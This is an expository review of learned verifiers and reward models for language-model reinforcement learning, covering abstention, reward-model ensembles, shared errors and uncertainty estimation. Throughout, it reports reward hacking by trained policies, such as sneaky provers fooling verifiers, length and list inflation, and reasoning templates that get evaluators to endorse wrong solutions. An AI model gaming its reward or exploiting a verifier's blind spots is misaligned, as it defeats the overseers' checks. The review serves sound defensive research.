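# Verifiers that withhold judgement when uncertain, as an alternative to worst-case robustness

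## Learned verifiers and the option to withhold a verdict

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer or argument is correct. Its judgement can serve as the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates sampled responses, called rollouts. The verifier scores each rollout, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

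Some verifiers are ordinary programs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and describe, among others, checkers that compare a final answer with a key and checkers that run code against tests. These suit mathematics and programming. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the reward in other domains is nearly always a stand-in, such as a rubric or a learned judge, for the real goal. A learned verifier gets its standards from data and makes mistakes that nobody intended.

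A policy rewarded for high scores tends to find a learned verifier's mistakes. One remedy would be a verifier that is right on every possible input. Another is to let the verifier abstain, or withhold its verdict, when it is unsure or when an argument looks unlike anything in its training data.

### Optimising against a learned verifier

A reward model is a learned verifier that returns a number for how good a response is. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. A starting model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and training pushes the reward model to score the winner higher. The fit assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

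1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))),

where R is the score. A lead of two points then means that people pick a about 88% of the time. Nothing in the procedure defines quality. The data record only which of two texts somebody liked more.

There are two common ways to turn such a score into better outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights step by step to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty subtracted:

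R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β a positive constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. The KL penalty is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as π comes to favour responses that π₀ would rarely produce.

Best-of-n selection involves no training. The starting model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the method keeps only the highest-scoring one. This also shifts the output distribution, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand.

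### Why the verifier's data go stale

The reward model learned from the starting model's responses, but optimisation produces different ones. Ackermann and colleagues treat this shift as the underlying cause of the problem, and they show that unlimited data from the starting model would not fix it. A reward model never matches human judgement perfectly, so the one that best fits the old responses is generally not the one that best fits the new ones.

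Selecting the highest-scoring response makes matters worse because it favours responses the reward model overrates as well as good ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. If that score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, true quality would have kept rising too, only more slowly. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and in effect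 only stopped the policy earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

More preference data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

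Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the verifier's errors rather than by being correct or useful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward while lowering the expected true return. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Recorded cases of hacking are often crude. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a language-model judge tended to reward stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with material that overwhelmed the judging model. The developers stopped this by adding a style check.

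Better verifiers reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak learned verifier, which agreed with a reference panel of judges 76–82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. With the weak verifier, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. The strong verifier did better, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the new credit it gave the policy.

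### A prover that sets out to mislead

In ordinary training, a policy finds the verifier's errors through trial and reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI searched for such errors deliberately. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct, and a much larger prover to play two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it scored highly. In each new round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included earlier provers' solutions.

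The game has two goals. Completeness means that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same class. Soundness improved with the rounds. After the initial round, fresh sneaky provers found no exploit within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but verifiers a thousandth of its size stayed exploitable until round four. These results cover only the attacks that the team ran. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they have no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers, and they regard a perfectly robust verifier as unrealistic for both models and humans. They also had an answer key to train on, which is seldom available in the domains where people want learned verifiers.

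### Being right on every input

A verifier is robust in the worst case if it gives correct verdicts on every allowed input, including inputs chosen to mislead it. How hard this is to achieve depends a good deal on which inputs are allowed.

Researchers define worst-case robustness narrowly for image classifiers. The attacker starts from a real photograph and may change each pixel by at most, say, 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little to change what the picture shows. A decade of work has not solved even this problem. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 classifiers hardened against such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. On average, they labelled 87.5% of unaltered images and 53.4% of attacked images correctly. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of matching design. The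 top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench gets 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under attack.

Informal arguments have no such small neighbourhood. Changing one inequality sign can make a correct proof wrong, and two correct proofs may have no sentence in common. An argument can also use a word in two senses, apply a theorem whose conditions do not hold, or misreport a figure, and nobody can list every possible error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that research on attacking language models almost always leaves the space of attacks unbounded, and they see little hope there for defences with principled foundations. They discuss attacks that elicit harmful text, but the space of attacks on a verifier of free-form arguments is also unbounded.

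### What abstention asks for instead

The proposal is to let the verifier withhold a verdict as well as approve or reject, and to replace worst-case robustness with a weaker requirement. Worst-case robustness requires the verifier to approve every correct argument and reject every wrong one. The weaker requirement is only that every argument the verifier approves is correct. Rejecting a wrong argument and withholding a verdict on it are therefore equally safe. Usefulness is a separate requirement, judged on average, and is met if the verifier approves enough correct arguments on ordinary inputs to be worth running.

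A verifier that can abstain must still never wrongly approve an argument, whatever the policy writes. This may be easier to achieve than judging every argument correctly, because the verifier doesn't need to find the flaw in a bad argument and only needs to detect that it is uncertain.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) traces the option to withhold a verdict to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a reject option and Rivest and Sloan's 1988 work on learners that may say "I don't know". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that is the closest precedent for using this option against an adversary. A defender submits a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers see all the code and may submit any picture, provided that human judges agree unanimously on what it shows. The program may abstain on every attack, but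 the defender loses if it makes a single confident error. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules allow abstention on at most 20% of a private set of clean images.

The project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describes the open contest as still in preparation, so how it would have gone is unknown. The page also lists a warm-up against fixed attacks, in which an entry from December 2019 scored 100% on every test. An ordinary network in the warm-up was allowed to skip the 20% of images it was least confident about. It classified all the remaining clean images correctly, but only 1.6% of the remaining images under one of the pixel attacks, so its confidence was no guide to its errors under that attack.

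A third verdict also lets a verifier distinguish "this is wrong" from "I cannot tell from what I have". *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that check an agent's steps before they take effect, points out that a two-way verdict turns both into a rejection.

Some invented counts make the terms concrete. Suppose that a verifier goes through 1,000 arguments, of which 600 are correct.

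| Verdict | Correct arguments | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 | 4 |
| Rejected | 30 | 236 |
| Withheld | 120 | 160 |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the verifier gives a verdict, here 720 in 1,000, or 72%. The false-approval rate, as defined in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), is the share of wrong arguments that the verifier approves, here four in 400, or 1%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct arguments that the verifier does not approve. This includes the 120 on which it withholds a verdict as well as the 30 it rejects, so the rate is 150 in 600, or 25%.

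The four false approvals amount to a 1% rate only on this batch of arguments, and a policy in training generates its own arguments. If it learns to produce the kind that was wrongly approved, the share of its wrong arguments that the verifier approves can rise towards 100% without any change in the verifier.

Now suppose the verifier withholds all 1,000 verdicts. It never makes a false approval, so it meets the safety requirement. But its coverage is zero, it approves none of the 600 correct arguments, and a policy learns nothing from it because every response earns the same reward. A low false-approval rate is therefore not very informative unless coverage is reported with it.

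### Christiano's routes to worst-case performance

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the bird-or-bicycle proposal, listed three ways to get good worst-case performance. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the model then trains on those inputs. Some failures will be too hard for the adversary to find and will still happen. Formal verification means proving that no bad input exists, which is very hard for a large network and even harder when nobody can specify what "bad" means. Transparency means looking inside the model for signs of how it would fail.

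Earlier versions of the list included implicit ensembles, such as Bayesian neural networks, which measure uncertainty by spreading probability over many possible models. Christiano dropped them after becoming more pessimistic about them, though he allowed that the area might still hold useful techniques. Abstention relies on a similar measure of uncertainty, whether it comes from one network or from an explicit ensemble of reward models.

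Withholding judgement can also be combined with adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a classifier that screens a text generator's output for descriptions of injuries to people. Human adversaries used software tools to search for the classifier's failures. The researchers also found that they could set its thresholds very conservatively, so that it blocked doubtful text as well as plainly bad text.

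Christiano also distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a novel situation that it has not learned to handle. In a malign failure, it still acts competently, but in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and hoped to rule out only malign ones.

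A verifier's misjudgement of a strange argument is, on its own, a benign failure, but Christiano noted that the line between benign and malign failure can blur. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly, then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The search will favour strategies for which the prediction is wrong, so simple incompetence ends up working against the person. A verifier that supplies a reward is in the same position as that faulty prediction. The research group FAR AI, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), likewise considers a helper model more likely to be exploited when it directly provides the training signal.

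Abstention is meant to keep such failures harmless. The verifier can be unable to judge many outputs, as long as the policy gains nothing by producing them. This requires unfamiliar outputs to be easier to detect than errors. That may not hold, since some formal results tie the difficulty of detecting bad inputs to that of classifying them. A withheld verdict must also enter the training run as some number or as a missing value, which leaves open what the policy learns from it.

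## Ensembles of reward models and the errors their members share

A verifier that withholds judgement when it is unsure needs a measure of its uncertainty. A single reward model returns only one number per response, and a score of 3 looks the same whether the training data contained a thousand similar responses or none. One way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several reward models for the same job and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty.

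Preference data are finite, so many different reward models fit them about equally well. These models have to give similar scores to responses like those in the data, but they can disagree on other responses. If each model has picked up different accidental rules, their scores on those other responses should vary widely. A response that exploits one member's mistake would then get a high score from that member and ordinary scores from the others.

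### Training the members and combining their scores

Each member starts as a language model pretrained to predict general text. Developers replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, then fine-tune the network on preference comparisons. The easiest way to keep the members from coming out identical is to vary the random seed, which sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Developers can also give each member a different sample of the comparisons. Pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute.

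All K members then score every response, and a rule turns the scores R₁, …, R_K into one reward. The usual rules are:

- the mean of the K scores
- the median
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the spread, where the spread is the standard deviation or the variance of the scores and λ is a positive constant.

If one member in five overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by 1 point. The median hardly moves, and the minimum is not too high as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. Subtracting the spread from the mean lowers a response's score more when the members disagree more about it.

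An abstaining verifier could use the same scores more directly, by withholding its verdict whenever their spread exceeds some limit. Most of the experiments below instead feed a combined score into the optimisation, so they test whether disagreement identifies the right responses but do not test abstention itself.

### Why the scores need a common zero

The preference formula used to train reward models depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so each member's zero point is arbitrary.

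Suppose that model A gives two answers scores of 1 and 2, while model B gives them 2 and 0. The minimum favours the first answer, by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of B's scores leaves its two-point preference for the first answer and its fit to the data unchanged, but the minimum becomes 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so the choice flips. Both minimums now come from A, so B no longer affects the choice. The shift doesn't affect the mean's choice between answers to one prompt, because the first answer leads by half a point in both cases.

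*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small term to the training loss. The term penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls their mean towards zero. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as "supported by the source" or "unsupported", already have a fixed zero and need no adjustment.

Ensemble members can also score on different scales. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shift and rescale each judge's scores using held-out data. They point out that this still leaves offsets specific to individual prompts. Such an offset raises the measured disagreement on every answer to a prompt but doesn't indicate which answer is better. A verifier that abstained on high disagreement would then needlessly withhold verdicts on all the answers to that prompt.

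### Tests against a simulated gold reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reused the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. They trained reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences on 46,000 prompts. To mimic the frequent disagreement among human annotators, they also made a version of the data with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five members, which shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in random seed.

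The study compared a single reward model with three ways of combining the scores of five. The first took their mean. The second, "worst-case optimisation", took the minimum, so "worst case" here refers to the lowest-scoring member, not to correctness on every input. The third, "uncertainty-weighted optimisation", subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean.

For best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean ever led to a falling gold score, and only when the labels were noisy.

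The fall in the gold score was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on a reward. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules made the fall smaller but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and this reduced performance considerably.

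The variance between members during PPO shows why the penalty helped. When the reward was the members' mean, this variance grew about 2.5-fold over training with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones, as the policy drifted towards responses on which the members disagreed. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. This is good evidence that disagreement flags some exploits. An ensemble of four or five members provided most of the benefit.

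### Members that share their pretraining

All the members of those ensembles started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found signs that sharing a pretrained model was a weakness. They fine-tuned ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, giving each member a new output layer and a random half of the data.

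To test whether disagreement predicted error, the researchers needed data with known answers, so they trained one model on the full set of human comparisons, used it to relabel the data, and treated its probabilities as the truth. The correlation between the members' variance and their error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 at best, for an ensemble of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test, requesting labels for the comparisons the members disagreed on most worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

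The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Disagreement among the members was a weak measure of uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuning leaves all the members close to their common starting point. They saw a trade-off, because staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from so little preference data but also keeps the members alike.

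Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within each size, only the random seed varied, which changed the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model on each task with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

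The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer relying on ordinary validation would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

The reward models' scores differed more on outputs that one of the models had selected. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Every model gave unselected summaries an average score of 0.67. Two models from the same run chose the same summary as the best of the 64 in 43% of cases, against 26% for models from different runs. Larger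 models did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning also made the members' rankings diverge, most strongly when the KL penalty was weak.

So part of what looks like agreement within a fine-tuned family is a shared inheritance, and models from outside the family do not confirm it. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five both ways and measured how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, in the judgement of a larger evaluator. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models:

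| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

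On Reddit summaries, pretraining the ensemble members separately improved results more than going from one model to five. The rule for combining their scores mattered less. The plain mean did best except on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models, where the conservative rules were slightly better. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used reward models of just 44 million parameters. In their best-of-n selection, the mean failed only when the labels were noisy. Conservative rules seem to be worth using when the individual members are unreliable.

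Under reinforcement learning, even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not always prevent reward hacking. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models. The score fell less, from −0.34 to −0.82, for the mean of five separately pretrained models.

The evaluator's scores were probably too high as well, because it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. A second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 not trained on those data, found more reward hacking.

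### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained policies' outputs and found five patterns that the ensemble encouraged, just as its individual members did.

In dialogue, policies learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After training, lists made up roughly half of the responses from policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries, which were rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. All the members favoured summaries that asserted very little, because these contained little that could be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task.

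In the Reddit case, a harmless tendency became a hack. People in the preference data favoured slightly longer summaries that copied slightly more, so every reward model learned to favour them too. Optimisation then made summaries far longer, with far more copying, than any that people had compared. The reward models had no data on such summaries, but they all kept rewarding extra length and copying. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

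### What disagreement leaves out

A little algebra shows that this limit does not depend on the rule for combining scores. Write the score that member k gives a response as

R_k = r + c + u_k,

where r is the true reward, c is an error common to all members and u_k is an error peculiar to member k. Let ū be the average of the individual errors. The mean score is then r + c + ū, and member k differs from the mean by

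R_k − (r + c + ū) = u_k − ū.

The shared error c cancels out of these differences. The standard deviation, the variance and the gap between any two members depend only on them, so none of these measures depends on c.

Suppose an exploit has a true reward of 0, a shared error of 2, and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. An honest answer has a true reward of 1, no shared error, and individual errors with the same standard deviation. The penalty weight λ is 1.

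| | True reward | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0 | 1.55, 1.85, 2.00, 2.15, 2.45 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Honest answer | 1 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15, 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The exploit scores one point higher than the honest answer under every rule, including the median. The penalty removes only 0.3 of the shared error of 2. A penalty weight of about 6.7 would remove the whole error, but it would lower the honest answer's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. If the members agreed more closely on the honest answer, with a spread of 0.1, a weight above 5 would rank it first. A developer would need to know the size of the shared error already to know to choose that weight.

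Abstention has the same problem. A verifier that withheld its verdict whenever the spread exceeded 0.5 would judge both answers and score the exploit higher. With a limit below 0.3, it would withhold its verdict on both.

Ensembles do work well against an error that only one member makes. If one member scores a worthless response at 10 and the other four score it at 0, the mean is again 2, but the standard deviation is 4, so the penalised score is −2 and the minimum is 0.

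Afrin and Shihab work out the same split for averages over many responses. If the shared and individual errors are independent, the error of the ensemble mean has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the members' scores, is

((K − 1)/K) · Var(u).

Adding members shrinks the individual term in the first expression but doesn't change Var(c). Either of the two quantities can also be large while the other is small. Members with large independent errors disagree a lot even though their mean is fairly reliable, and a large shared error makes them agree on a wrong score.

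The shared part of the members' errors can also be expressed as a correlation. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging K members reduces the variance as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would. That number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 2. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the corresponding limit on accuracy. By its formula, if each model is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.25, five models together are right 94% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 98%.

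### Shared error and the ensemble's own scores

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can recover their shared error without outside information or further assumptions. If some responses are better than assumed by an amount h, and every member's error on them is lower by the same h, the scores stay the same. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell a response that all members overrate by 2 points from one that really is 2 points better.

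This also explains how ensembles can be proven to work and still be hacked in experiments. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy trained optimally, under a KL penalty, on the average of n reward models approaches the true reward of a policy trained on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose scores average out to the true reward on every response, so c in the notation above is zero everywhere. List formatting and excess length are systematic biases, which the paper leaves to future work.

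Selection then magnifies any error left in the ensemble mean. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the ensemble overrates the best of n samples by at most √(2v log n) on average. Here v describes the size of the error in the ensemble mean, and the errors are assumed to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound is 2.9√v for 64 samples and 4.1√v for 4,096. Adding members lowers v only as far as their shared error allows. The result applies to a finite search, not to a policy whose training keeps changing the kind of response it writes.

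### Attempts to make the members differ

Reward models in an ensemble should share fewer errors if they are less alike. Pretraining each one separately makes them differ to a degree, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times, so several groups have looked for cheaper ways to do this.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. The members of an ensemble can then share one large network, each with its own correction. For Llama 2 7B, the corrections came to 1.25% of the parameters. Members built this way were too similar for their disagreement to be of much use.

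Zhai and colleagues added a training term that encourages the members to differ. They stack the members' A matrices into one matrix. If the members are identical, the stack has the same rank as a single A, and if all their rows are linearly independent, its rank is that of a single A multiplied by the number of members. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the term increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the overall size of the weights. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the mean score minus a multiple of the amount by which the members' standard deviation exceeds its running average, so typical disagreement carries no penalty.

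On dialogue data with Llama 2 7B, the diversity term raised accuracy only from 71.0% to 72.0% and slightly reduced calibration error. On summaries with a smaller model, it made no difference to accuracy. Its effect on how disagreement grew during training was more interesting. Disagreement in the plain LoRA ensemble rose sharply early on, so good and over-optimised responses soon looked equally uncertain, whereas in the diversified ensemble it rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. A policy trained on the mean of the diversified ensemble still over-optimised. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty stopped this, though they warn that it may also hold back good responses close to the training data.

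The diversity term makes the members' weights differ, but an ensemble's protection comes from its members making different errors. Two members can have linearly independent corrections and still both prefer long answers, particularly if both learned from the same comparisons.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output layers on one shared network and took the minimum of their scores. This worked about as well as using three separate reward models and took less compute. The similar performance may mean that the three separate models were not very different to begin with.

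Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, score with a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They copy parts of one network into eight "experts", train the enlarged network so that seven of them can specialise while one stays active throughout, and then average the experts' weights to produce the final model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the better versions generally kept a higher gold score during PPO than four-seed ensembles combined by mean, minimum or variance penalty, though the gold score still fell after its peak. The true decline may have been larger, because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, which made the evaluator too lenient in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

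### How much independence current models offer

Like changing the seed, using models from different developers has not eliminated shared errors, though it seems to be a stronger form of diversity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy rewarded by the average of four evaluators from different model families still found reasoning templates that got most of the evaluators to endorse wrong solutions.

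Afrin and Shihab estimated that the errors of four judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. This corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The judges' errors may be somewhat less correlated than this, because the study measured them against another learned model, and Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in such a reference model looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

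A second audit used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab had every possible combination of five judges pick one. The five together chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and overrated their choices much less. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain mean. Still, the mean of all five picked a correct solution for only 10% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have found one for about 37%. The solution writer was weak and the test had only 120 problems, so these figures are weak evidence about stronger systems.

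Measuring shared error properly requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or an exact checker. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures are enough to cancel the noise in each, if their errors are independent of one another and of the judges' errors. They use this result to derive a guarantee for finite searches. With the 80 mathematics problems available, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful version would need around 100,000 pairs of responses.

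Independent standards of comparison are also scarce on the tasks where learned verifiers matter most. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models from different families as candidate standards. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

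## Estimating uncertainty with a single verifier

Training and running an ensemble of full reward models takes a lot of compute, and its members still share errors. Other methods get an uncertainty estimate from one network, either by working out how tightly the training data constrain its weights or by training it to output a margin of error with each score. A high estimate can reflect either a lack of relevant data or disagreement among the people who labelled the data.

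### Missing data and divided raters

A reward model may estimate a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another because raters split evenly on many similar comparisons, or because the training data contained none. Uncertainty from missing data is epistemic, and more comparisons would reduce it. Rater disagreement, a form of aleatoric uncertainty, remains however many labels a developer collects.

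Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, give a standard way to separate the two. Let Y be 1 if a rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p_θ be the probability of Y = 1 under model weights θ. Many settings of θ remain plausible after training, and across them

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

Var_θ(p_θ) is the epistemic part, the spread among plausible models. E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)] is the randomness in raters' choices that would remain even if we knew the right model.

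If every plausible model gives a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the rater part is 0.25. If half the models give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the rater part is 0.09. In both cases the total is 0.25 and the average prediction is 0.5, so a verifier that only checked how close its prediction was to 0.5 could not distinguish them.

A verifier might reasonably withhold its verdict either when raters disagree or when it has too little data, but reward hacking is mostly a problem of the second kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic. When raters are split and data are plentiful, a middling score is about right, so a policy has little to exploit.

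The split also depends on the assumed model of raters. *RewardUQ* makes the usual assumption that each response has one true reward and that the preference formula accounts for all the randomness in people's choices, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the reward itself as random. It uses a probabilistic output layer to capture variation in human preferences, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several such models.

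### Small heads on one shared network

A language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, which is a vector of numbers. A small output network called a head then turns z into a score. Training K heads on the same embedding takes much less compute than training K reward models. As with a full ensemble, the reward r is the mean of the K scores and the uncertainty u is their standard deviation.

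*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, on a frozen language model. One training term keeps each head's weights near their random starting values, so the heads stay different. A second term, which full ensembles also need, centres the scores on zero.

The heads can disagree only about information the embedding contains. If the language model gives a valid proof and a subtly broken one almost the same vector, each head will score them almost the same, so the spread across heads will not distinguish them. Sharing a pretrained model already limited the ensembles of full reward models, and sharing a frozen embedding limits the heads even more.

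### How tightly the data pin down the weights

A Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained model and estimates how far its weights could move before the model fitted the data noticeably worse. Near the best-fitting weights θ̂, it replaces the log-probability of the weights with a quadratic. This gives a normal distribution over the weights, centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log-probability at θ̂.

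For a single linear head, r = θᵀz, the formulas are short:

H = Σ w_i (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)(z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)ᵀ + λI,  u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The sum runs over the training comparisons. The vectors z_i⁺ and z_i⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, w_i is larger when the model scores the two similarly, and λ sets how strongly training favours small weights. *RewardUQ* drops the factors w_i to save computation. H then depends on which comparisons raters saw, not on how they answered, so u excludes rater disagreement and is the same for a thousand split votes as for a thousand unanimous ones.

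The formula assigns higher uncertainty to a response whose features rarely differed between the compared responses. Suppose the embedding has two features, and in each of 1,000 comparisons the responses differed by one unit in feature A and not at all in feature B. With λ = 1 and no factors w_i, the diagonal entries of H are 1,001 and 1. A response with one unit of A then has an uncertainty of about 0.03, while a response with one unit of B has an uncertainty of 1.

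A response with ten units of A, far more than in anything the raters compared, still has an uncertainty of only 0.32. If A is length and the head gives it a weight of 0.5, length adds 5 points to the reward with hardly any warning. The formula assumes that reward keeps rising linearly with length, which was false for the Reddit summaries that grew longer under optimisation.

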